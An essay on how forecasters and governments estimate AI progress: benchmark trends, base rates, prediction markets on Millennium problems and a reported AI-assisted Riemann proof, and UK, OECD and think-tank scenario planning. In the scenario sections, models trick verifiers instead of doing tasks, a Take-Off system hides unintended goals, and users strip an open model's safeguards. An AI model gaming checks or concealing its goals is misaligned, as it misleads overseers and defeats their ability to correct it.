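The last score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50 in the original. Epoch's correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, across every tier. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had been flawed, and every flaw had made it impossible to get credit for a problem, a score of 5% would correspond to about 9% on the sound problems, and 48% to about 83%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the correction could account for much of the second rise, though very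 little of the first.

Epoch's overall index moved much more evenly. Its best score was 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Between the last two dates, it rose about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch gives as the trend since September 2024.

The two records are compatible. Epoch builds the index by assuming that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve:

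score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise. On an invented test with D = 160 and a = 0.4, a model at 155 points scores 12%, one at 160 scores 50%, and one at 165 scores 88%. If ability rose by 15 points a year, scores would go from 12% to 88% in eight months without any jump in ability.

Steady progress can therefore explain the jump in measured success on FrontierMath. The index shows no sign of a jump in general ability up to September 2026. However, Epoch found that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and long reasoning. These methods seem to have sped up progress without producing a leap, which fits Christiano's view better than Byrnes's.

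The mathematical results of 2026 also came in stages, but very quickly, from the unit distance problem in May to the Riemann hypothesis in November. It is unclear from this sequence how much of the progress came from better models and how much from running more agents. Researchers could test this by giving an older model the same number of attempts and the same checkers, and counting how many of the problems it solved.

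Neither record tests Byrnes's prediction, because he expects the jump to come from a different kind of system, which might not appear on the index until shortly before it surpasses people. The index is also an average of tests with known answers, so its smoothness is much better evidence about general ability than about originality.

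## How forecasters put a date or a probability on it

Forecasters try to put their expectations of AI into dates and probabilities that people can check later. The Millennium Prize Problems are a good test of their methods, because many people made predictions about them before the results of autumn 2026. At the start of that year, mathematicians had solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, and forecasters had to judge how likely it was that somebody would soon solve another.

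### Counting past solutions

A base rate is the frequency of similar events in the past. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a record into a forecast. It assumes that every possible yearly rate was equally likely beforehand and then takes account of what happened. With one solution in the 26 years to early 2026,

chance of a solution next year = (successes + 1) / (years + 2) = (1 + 1) / (26 + 2) ≈ 7%

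The added 1 and 2 keep the rule from assigning zero probability to anything that has never happened. The same reasoning gives a probability of about 29% for at least one solution within five years and 47% within ten.

The estimate depends on which years the forecaster counts. Dan Mayland is a superforecaster, a name that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave to the most accurate 2% of people in a forecasting tournament. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he objects to counting only the years since the Millennium Prize began, because the seven prize problems are about 100 years old on average. One solution among seven problems over 100 years implies about a 0.9% chance per year that one of the remaining six would be solved. That figure is too low because the Clay Institute chose only problems that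 were still open in 2000, so none of them could have been solved before then.

To avoid relying on one success, Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a larger sample, notable conjectures collected from Wikipedia, and finds that they had a half-life of about 117 years. At that rate, a conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in a given year, however long it has been open, and the chance that at least one of six is resolved is about 3.5%. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that the hardest ones may become notable because they are hard. The rate also depends on how much effort people made, which may have been very little for the Riemann hypothesis, as the title of Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* suggests.

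All these figures assume that the past rate of solutions will continue. That rate depends on how many serious attempts there are and how likely each is to succeed, and AI changed both. Laplace's rule adjusts slowly to such changes. A forecaster who adds 2026 to the long record as a second successful year gets (2 + 1) / (27 + 2), or about 10%, for 2027. If she starts counting on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced its unit distance result, two of the next six months contain a claimed solution, and the rule gives about a 96% chance of another within a year. Neither estimate is very reliable, since the long record mostly covers people working without these models and the short one starts at a date she picked because successes followed it.

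### Extending a trend

Another method is to measure how fast AI is improving and extend the line. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that this length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. If the doubling continues,

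waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

Suppose models could do four-hour tasks in August 2025. To forecast when they will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a forecaster must decide how long a task it is. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks, or 240 working hours, which is 5.9 doublings from four hours. Masullo has spent almost 12 years on his draft, or about 24,000 hours, which is 12.6 doublings.

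| Length of the task | Doubling every 135 days | Doubling every 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 12 years | Spring 2030 | Late 2032 |

All four dates are later than the proof, but most published forecasts were even later. The comparison is rough because METR measures what a model does alone, and Alpöge guided Claude throughout. It also treats the Riemann hypothesis as a long task rather than one that needs an unusual idea. Kekulé's idea that benzene is a ring was short, and measuring how many hours chemists could concentrate would not have predicted when someone would think of it.

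Benchmark scores have a similar gap. Epoch's index estimates a test's difficulty from how models have done on it, so a problem that every model has failed has only a lower limit on its difficulty. It might be two points above the best model's ability or two hundred, so forecasters can't use a steady rise of 14 points a year to predict when a model will first solve it.

Trends can also lead forecasters to expect progress too soon. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might manage eight-hour tasks by August 2025, and they did not. But over the following year, forecasters more often underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited his March 2025 projections of where a continued trend would lead by the end of 2026 and found them too low.

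### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of over 330 AI researchers, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. It asked them how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among the experts and 20.5% among the superforecasters.

The panel's median was close to a base rate, even though panels can use information that a formula leaves out. The question required the Clay Institute to recognise the solution by the end of 2030. It can't do that until two years after publication, so a solution had to be published by the end of 2028 to count. Laplace's rule gives about a 19% chance of a solution in the three years from 2026 to 2028. The panel's median matches that figure if we assume that nearly every solution would involve AI and that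 the Clay Institute would act promptly. The match doesn't show how the panellists reasoned, but the median gives little sign that they expected AI to help solve such problems sooner.

Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 figure was so low because of the two-year rule. His 2030 figure was higher than the panel's mainly because Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had said at the beginning of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports later suggested Hassabis meant Navier–Stokes. Mayland seems to have trusted him more than most panellists did. Hassabis was nearly right about the date and apparently right about the problem, though OpenAI announced the result rather than Google DeepMind.

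Todd found the same pattern more widely when he scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what company leaders promised in six months took between six and 18 months. This correction is useful for the period he studied, but company leaders have a commercial reason to promise a lot, and the rule would have worked badly in a period when progress stalled.

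### Putting research taste into a model

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, includes research taste in its model as a quantity. In simplified form,

research progress = research taste × number of experiments

Taste here means how much a research group learns from an average experiment. Doubling taste is worth as much as doubling the number of experiments. Coding agents and extra computing power increase the number of experiments, while better judgement about which ones to run increases taste. More capable AI has better taste, which speeds up research and so produces more capable AI.

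The forecast depends heavily on how much more the best researchers learn from an experiment than typical ones do, and on how fast AI improves across that range. The project's estimates of both rest largely on judgement, because nobody has measured either directly. Suppose the best researcher's taste is three standard deviations above the median, and that researcher learns four times as much per experiment as the median one. If AI's taste starts at the median and improves by one standard deviation a year, after three years AI will also learn 4 times as much per experiment as the median researcher. If it improves by two a year, and the scale continues beyond the best humans, AI will learn 16 times as much after three years.

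Experiments could replace some of this judgement. Wen and colleagues compared a trained system with human experts at picking the better of two AI research ideas. Repeating that test with each new model would show how fast one kind of research taste improves, though probably not the kind needed for breakthroughs.

The model mainly predicts a date for automating AI research, not for a discovery in mathematics, but forecasters can apply its logic to the Millennium problems by multiplying the old rate of progress. If AI made mathematicians three times as productive, Laplace's 7% a year would become about 20%, and at ten times as productive it would become about 52%. This would have been a sensible way to think about 2026, but nobody knew the multiplier at the start of the year.

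### What people predicted before the proof

Many predictions about the Riemann hypothesis come from Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, and Manifold, which runs markets that mostly use play money. Two Metaculus pages, *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* by casens (2021) and *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* by isinlor (2020), list the values that related questions had in 2025. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had separate answers for people, AI and both together. The aggregator CoinRithm recorded another Manifold market in June 2026. Mowshowitz and Häggström collected the last predictions before the proof.

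| When | Question | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | When will someone settle the Riemann hypothesis? | April 2044 | casens |
| November 2025 | When will someone settle it? (part of a question on all six open problems) | December 2059 | isinlor |
| November 2025 | When will someone solve the next Millennium problem? | September 2031 | isinlor |
| February 2026 | Who will prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2028? | Human and AI together 20%, AI 3%, human 1.7%, nobody 75% | Manifold |
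| June 2026 | Will an AI program settle it before 2035? | 42% | CoinRithm |
| October 2026 | When might a proof come? (Terence Tao) | 2050 | Häggström |
| Mid-November 2026 | When will someone settle it? (Metaculus) | 2035 | Mowshowitz |

All the dates except Tao's are medians, which don't show the full range of a forecast. In July 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance to a date before June 2030, so a proof in November 2026 was early, but they hadn't ruled it out. The February market's forecast was closest to what happened, but the market was tiny, so this is weak evidence.

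The superforecasters did badly too. According to Understanding AI, the ones the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. The two figures are compatible if forecasters thought people and AI were about equally likely to solve one.

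Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise does not prove that a 10% forecast was unreasonable. It does favour forecasters who gave a higher probability. If one had said 10% and another 40%, the event would be four times as likely under the second forecast. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. Lower scores are better. Here the 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the 40% forecast scores 0.36.

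Astral Codex Ten describes two possible explanations for a run of such misses. One is that AI abilities tend to rise together, so several years of misses may amount to one large mistake, and forecasters might do better in future. The other is that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly may work badly for AI, while reasoning from a big idea such as scaling may work better. A few more years of results would help show which explanation is right. The best AI forecasting systems now match top humans on ordinary questions, but they have also underestimated AI progress.

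Some forecasts have also been right. In November 2024, Metaculus users gave AI a 1% chance of solving a Millennium problem before July 2025, and no AI did. The question, by clearthis and Caracoa, was *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. In April 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%. That low forecast was also right, but only because Anthropic's mathematician proved the hypothesis first.

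### Where the errors came from

Some of the published numbers were out of date when people quoted them. Mowshowitz points out that the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and that many users don't update their predictions. Suppose that years ago 40 people predicted 2045 and never came back, while 20 people recently predicted 2029. The unweighted median is 2045, although everyone who has made a prediction lately expects 2029. Metaculus gives more weight to recent predictions, which reduces this effect but can't remove it when few people return. Mowshowitz thinks the users' real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

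Small groups also gave inconsistent answers, so no single one of these numbers represents the view of forecasters in general. The two 2025 estimates for the Riemann hypothesis, from 65 and 21 people on the same site, are more than 15 years apart. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had closed by January 2025 at 58%, which conflicts with the later median of September 2031 for the next solution.

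#### What counts as a solution by AI

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide a forecast question. They turn out to matter a great deal here, because people and AI worked together. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is much stricter about AI's role than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel question. The Riemann proof would fare differently under each rule, as of early December 2026:

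| Question | What AI must do | Who must accept the result | Does the Riemann proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Solve the problem or substantially assist | The Clay Institute | Not before late 2028, and then only if specialists judge Claude's part important enough |
| Metaculus | Solve it while operating independently | A peer-reviewed mathematics journal | No, because Alpöge guided the work |
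| Manifold, February 2026 | Work alone or with a person, as separate answers | Leading experts and a prestigious journal | Probably as a collaboration, once a journal publishes it |

Under the panel's rule, AI has substantially assisted if five specialists would agree that its contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Claude's suggestion of √X for the length of the chain would be hard to judge, because a specialist who agrees with Alpöge that it seems obvious in hindsight might conclude that a person would have found it.

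The panel question also shows that a forecaster can give a low probability and still think highly of AI. Someone who knew in 2025 what would happen in November 2026 should still have answered almost 0% for 2027, because of the two-year rule. Even 2030 is uncertain, because the Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would push recognition of the Riemann proof to 2033. In December, Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reported that Clay's president, Martin Bridson, had told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, since its rules predate modern AI.

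Loose wording causes the opposite problem. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* said the model could use anything, including the internet. A user objected that this made the question almost the same as whether anyone would prove the hypothesis, because an AI could write out a human's proof. On Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?*, the creator explained that a second proof by AI would not count if a person had already found one, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Two people who expect the same events can give very different probabilities if they read such questions differently.

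#### Insight as a separate ingredient

The most interesting error was to assume that AI would first solve problems that known methods could solve, and would need something else, perhaps decades later, to help with the deepest ones. Tao's view in October that a proof would need a new kind of AI was an example. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Lean files, told Scientific American that if an AI could prove the hypothesis, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". He seems to have pictured a system far beyond people in general, though he gave no date. Instead, the proof came from a person and a model working together, while similar models were still poor at judging whether an experiment tested an idea fairly.

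The proof may have needed less new mathematics than people assumed, or the model may have been able to supply more of it. Häggström thinks that calling the problem easier than expected is mostly a way to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion, but it may be partly true, given how much of the code restates existing theory. Either way, anyone who added decades for a missing ingredient misjudged the problem or the model, and may have made the same mistake about other problems that seem to need a great insight.

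Forecasters could also have taken warning from earlier AI progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had never proved any fixed limit below 1/2 on the zeros' distance from that line, but AI had already reduced the limit to 3/8, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The evening before Alpöge's announcement, somebody at a dinner asked Aaronson, a computer scientist, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that people shouldn't be sure of such things anymore. He gave no probability, so nobody can score his answer, but he had noticed partial progress that a base rate ignores.

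#### The forecast that Claude made

Mowshowitz reports that when someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Bergal's half-life gives 0.065% for the same period. Claude's estimate was close to what the historical record implies, with no visible allowance for the results of 2026.

Claude later said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence. People don't often ask about a 40-day window for a problem that has been open since 1859. Suppose there was a 0.05% chance that a proof already existed, and someone who knew of it was 100 times as likely as anyone else to ask. The question alone would then raise the chance to almost 5%. This mistake is specific to how the forecast was requested, but it also matters for markets, where some traders may know about unpublished work.

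### Revisions since November

The largest revision concerned P versus NP, another Millennium problem. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. A completed Sudoku is easy to check, for example, but a very large one may be extremely hard to fill in. In the week of the Riemann proof, the odds on a real-money market that someone would settle the problem before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%.

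Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low and has no strong opinion about the new price for 2028. The size of the jump is easier to defend than it looks. Going from 5% to 50% makes sense if the news was 19 times as likely in a world where someone settles P versus NP by then as in a world where nobody does. That would be true if AI had a 40% chance of helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis by November in the first world and about a 2% chance in the second. Many forecasters had given the proof a chance about that low.

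In *167 Years, Then a Week*, Herbst (2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof of a related problem that computer scientists have treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s. Forgacs writes in *AI, kvantové počítače a budúcnosť krypta* that nobody had checked that proof by hand as of early December. He also reports that in June the computer scientist Lance Fortnow did not expect to see P versus NP settled in his lifetime, while in November Aaronson thought that a proof was not far off.

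Mowshowitz has a stronger objection to the market's shortest forecast, which gave a 16% chance of a verified solution within 37 days. If the chance were spread evenly over time, a 50% probability before 2028 would imply only about 6% for those 37 days. Traders could justify the higher figure only if they thought somebody probably had a proof already or was very close to one. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) quotes analysts who said on 27 November that the problem remained unsolved.

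Forecasts for the rest of science are much vaguer. Bridson expects that AI may soon bring breakthroughs that researchers had thought were decades away, but Globes gives no field or date. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported on 29 November. AGI might make discoveries in chemistry or physics, but his estimate doesn't cover how long they would take to test.

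Other forecasters revised their expectations about AI research itself. Paul Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the series of lectures he gave in November. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody acts to slow progress. Both forecasts came before the Riemann announcement. Mowshowitz attributes the wave of revisions mainly to a METR report from inside Anthropic, and thinks people should have made many of them months earlier.

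Physics shows why it is hard to be more specific. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a paper, written with GPT-6 Astra, on a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. Nathaniel Craig, who had used the same model on a particle physics problem that had been open for more than 50 years, says the approach needs further work before anyone can use it. A forecaster who wants to date AI's first breakthrough in physics would have to decide whether such a paper counts when it appears, when other physicists accept it, or when an experiment confirms it. For a theory of quantum gravity, those dates could be decades apart.

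## How governments and institutes plan without a probability

Governments have to make some decisions about AI before forecasters agree on a date. Many governments use scenario planning, which compares several possible futures without saying how likely each one is. Planners choose the uncertainties that matter most, combine their possible outcomes into a few consistent scenarios, and check how a policy would perform in each. They call a policy robust if it works tolerably well in every scenario.

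Planners put most of their effort into reducing many combinations of outcomes to a few scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, built its first set in 2023. Staff took five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 2^5 = 32 combinations. They removed the implausible or contradictory ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

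### Four speeds of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The paper, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses evidence up to October 2025 and scores each future on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. On this scale, creativity means intentionally producing valuable, novel and surprising work and judging how good it is. AI systems of late 2024 scored 3 for creativity and 2 for problem solving.

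| By 2030, AI progress | Problem solving | Creativity | Longest software task | Longest mathematical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 2 | 3 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Slows | 3 | 3 | 2 days | 17 days |
| Continues | 4 | 4 | 24 days | Over a month |
| Accelerates | 5 | 5 | Over a month | Over a month |

The task lengths are time horizons like METR's, at a 50% success rate. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, or 24 working hours a day, so "2 days" means 48 hours of work, more than a normal working week. For software, they started from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before (7 months, then 9.1, then 11.8). If it accelerates, each takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure they admit is fairly arbitrary. If each doubling instead took 30% less time, the accelerated future would arrive in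 2027, and at 3% less, in 2034.

In the slowing scenario, AI gets better at solving problems while its creativity hardly changes, which is close to a ceiling on original ideas. AI matches human creativity only if progress accelerates. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether more reinforcement learning would produce original insights or current designs rule them out.

AI had passed the limits of the stalling scenario by early 2026. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that in February models could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time, while the scenario's limit was 4 hours. AI therefore didn't stall at its 2025 level, although it could still stall at a later one. In the slowing scenario, AI can do researcher-level structured reasoning in mathematics by 2030. OpenAI's October release suggests that models reached this nearly four years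 early. The table's figure of 17 days is a poor guide here because Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated it from a school mathematics competition.

It is less clear whether AI has passed the slowing scenario's limit on creativity, because there is no agreed score for the autumn results. A sceptic could also point to a variant of the stalling scenario called "AI as a Narrow Tool", which fits the mathematics of 2026 quite well. In it, systems improve at coding and proving theorems but at little else. But those systems can't link tasks together to reach a larger goal, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested carried whole research projects through to a paper, though a poor one.

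### The UK's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science published a new set of five scenarios in June 2026. The set uses six uncertainties, but the scenarios follow only three paths for AI's abilities.

- In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. AI supports scientific work but remains "limited at producing novel insights" and can't drive breakthroughs on its own. In Open Frontier, openly released models nearly catch up with the best private ones, and misuse is much worse.
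- In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues. AI contributes several important insights to fields such as biotechnology and energy, usually under high-level human direction. People keep most of their jobs in Augmented Growth, while unemployment reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029 and compresses decades of breakthroughs into years. The leading system also hides goals that its developers never intended.

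An annex describes the three paths in more detail. On the slow path, AI outperforms experts in checkable fields such as software, cybersecurity and optimisation. The annex gives mathematics as an example only on the middle path. By November 2026, models had settled problems that specialists had failed to settle for years, so in mathematics AI had arguably left the slow path within five months of publication.

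AI had still not clearly exceeded the slow path's limit on breakthroughs. Alpöge guided the Riemann proof, and nobody had shown that any of the more autonomous October results contained a breakthrough idea. AI hadn't clearly reached the middle path in biology either, since no one knew what Claude's enzyme system does. The slowdown starts only after 2028, so no result from 2026 could rule it out.

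The Government Office for Science's earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), had five scenarios. Two had the top score for capability, and one, AI Disappoints, was a slow future in which AI improves less than investors hoped. The new set has two slow futures and only one scenario with the top score. This doesn't necessarily mean the office has become more sceptical, because the scale has also changed. A score of 1 now describes systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

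The office also added a largely favourable scenario, Augmented Growth, in 2026 to give a more balanced picture. It had left such scenarios out of the earlier set because it wanted to test policies against difficulties.

Slow Burn warns about the 2030s. If present designs stop improving, developers will look for new ones, and a later breakthrough may catch institutions off guard. Byrnes expects a similar surprise.

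### A plateau set in 2026

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, the slowest of which is called Plateau. The centre stopped adding evidence in April 2025. In Plateau, developers run out of good training text and agents lose track of long tasks. Reinforcement learning works only in fields where someone has built a verifier, and models often learn to trick the verifier instead of doing the task. Investors lose patience, and progress flattens further by late 2026.

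Plateau contains no explicit limit on original ideas, but its assumptions imply one wherever nobody can build a good verifier. That limit remains plausible, but the timing was wrong. In the months when progress was supposed to be flattening, models produced the October release and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Epoch's index kept rising at about its usual rate.

Plateau has two endings. In early 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt with five times the computing power used for any earlier public model. In one ending the gains are modest and investors give up on ever-larger models. In the other, the company's new agent works reliably for much longer, but policymakers dismiss it as an isolated success. Four months later a rival matches it and releases its own model openly. By December people have removed that model's safeguards. The centre includes a halt in progress that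 ends suddenly among the futures it wants governments to plan for.

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. One question is whether agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, and others concern misuse, alignment (whether AI shares its developer's goals) and rivalry between the United States and China. None is about whether AI can make scientific discoveries outside AI research. A government that wants to plan for breakthroughs in medicine or physics would have to add that question.

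### One decision, with and without a probability

Suppose a government could prepare for AI with breakthrough ideas by building laboratories to test them quickly and training people to judge the risks. Its losses, in billions of pounds, might look like this:

| | AI plateaus | AI gains the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 30 |
| Don't prepare | 0 | 100 |

The 30 includes the cost of preparing. If p is the probability that AI gains the ability,

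average loss with preparation = 10(1 − p) + 30p = 10 + 20p

average loss without preparation = 100p

The two are equal when 80p = 10, so preparing is better if p is above 12.5%.

A government that refuses to estimate p can compare its options by regret instead, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. If AI plateaus, a government that prepared has a regret of 10, because its preparation was wasted. If AI gains the ability, a government that didn't prepare loses 100 when it could have lost 30, so its regret is 70. The greatest possible regret is therefore 10 with preparation and 70 without it. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose greatest regret is smallest, which here means preparing.

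The UK's earlier report used a looser version of this idea when it listed "low regret" policy areas. These included teaching people to use AI safely and working more closely with other countries, both of which the office expected to help in every scenario.

Savage's rule needs no probability, but it isn't neutral. With two options and two futures, it always gives the same answer as treating the futures as equally likely. Its answer also depends on which futures are listed. Suppose someone adds a future in which preparing does harm, costing 90, while doing nothing costs 0. The greatest regret of preparing rises to 90, and the rule now favours doing nothing, however unlikely the new future is.

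### Warning signs

The government may not have to choose immediately, because it could agree on a warning sign and start preparing only when the sign appears. Suppose that waiting leads to no loss if AI plateaus. If AI gains the ability, the loss is 40 if the warning comes in time to prepare and 100 if it doesn't. With a 20% chance that AI gains the ability, the average loss from preparing now is 14. The average loss from waiting is 8 if the warning always comes in time and 20 if it never does. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of a timely warning is above 50%.

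Policymakers explain the sign away in Plateau's second ending, which would be harder if they had agreed on it in advance. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold of a sustained twofold speed-up of AI development, at which two years of progress would take one. The Centre for Future Generations instead uses a threefold speed-up that agents could produce, even if nobody uses them that way. Researchers can test for this ability before it has any effect, but only indirectly. The centre used scores on seven machine-learning research tasks, and a high score on those doesn't show that a whole research programme would run three times as fast.

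A measured speed-up is better evidence, but it comes later. At its recent pace, Epoch's index rises 3.5 points in three months, and at double that pace it would rise 7. One unusually good model could account for the difference, so observers would have to wait for several more models before calling the change sustained. They would also need to agree on a baseline and a cause. The index's acceleration in 2024 seems to have come from better training methods, not from AI taking over the research.

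The longer a government takes to respond, the earlier it needs a warning sign. If an ability doubles every four months and the government needs a year to act, the ability will double three times before the response is ready. The warning threshold should then be no higher than one-eighth of the level that worries the government. If officials also need six months to confirm the sign, the total delay is 18 months and the threshold should be about one twenty-third of that level, since 2^(18/4) is about 22.6.

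Watching for warning signs works for an ability that grows steadily and only seems to arrive suddenly. In mathematics in 2026, for example, someone who had chosen the first AI solution of a well-known open problem as a sign would have seen it in May, six months before the Riemann proof. Signs of the Riemann proof itself would have given very little warning, because Alpöge published it five days after the decisive step.

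If the ability itself jumped, governments might have no time to respond. The Centre for Future Generations defines a "discontinuous take-off" as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. No parliament could design a response that quickly. Rules that take effect automatically might still help, such as a requirement that developers stop a training run when a test reaches a certain score. Otherwise, governments would have to rely on preparations made before the warning.

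### The judgement inside unweighted scenarios

Critics can object that planning without probabilities hides a judgement but doesn't remove it. Someone has to decide which futures to include, and readers may treat five scenarios of equal length as equally likely. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, explaining that it did so because misuse matters more for policy, not because those futures are unlikely. That is a sensible way to find dangers, but a reader who sees only the finished set could easily conclude that open models nearly always lead to disaster.

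Britain's health department made a similar choice when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. It assumed AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it thought the important question was how the health service would use such systems, so its exercise did not test plans against either slow future. A plan to replace staff with AI could work in all three scenarios and still fail badly in Slow Burn.

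The planners reply that a number would be misleading. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which it says more data or calculation cannot resolve. The Centre for Future Generations decided against adding likelihoods because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it. Hobbs and colleagues found that their experts had little confidence in their own predictions. Most expected AI progress to slow or continue, but all considered a wide range of futures plausible. The probabilities also depend partly on what governments do, and the UK scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test their own.

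This is a good argument against demanding a precise probability, but a weaker one against giving a rough one. In the preparation example, officials only need to judge whether the chance is above one in eight, and experts whose forecasts differ by decades might still agree on that. If preparing cost 40 instead of 10, bringing the total cost to 60 if AI gained the ability, the break-even chance would be 50%, and many of the same experts would probably disagree about whether the chance was that high. Scenarios could still help the government improve its plan, but before the government spent the money, someone would have to judge which future seemed more likely.
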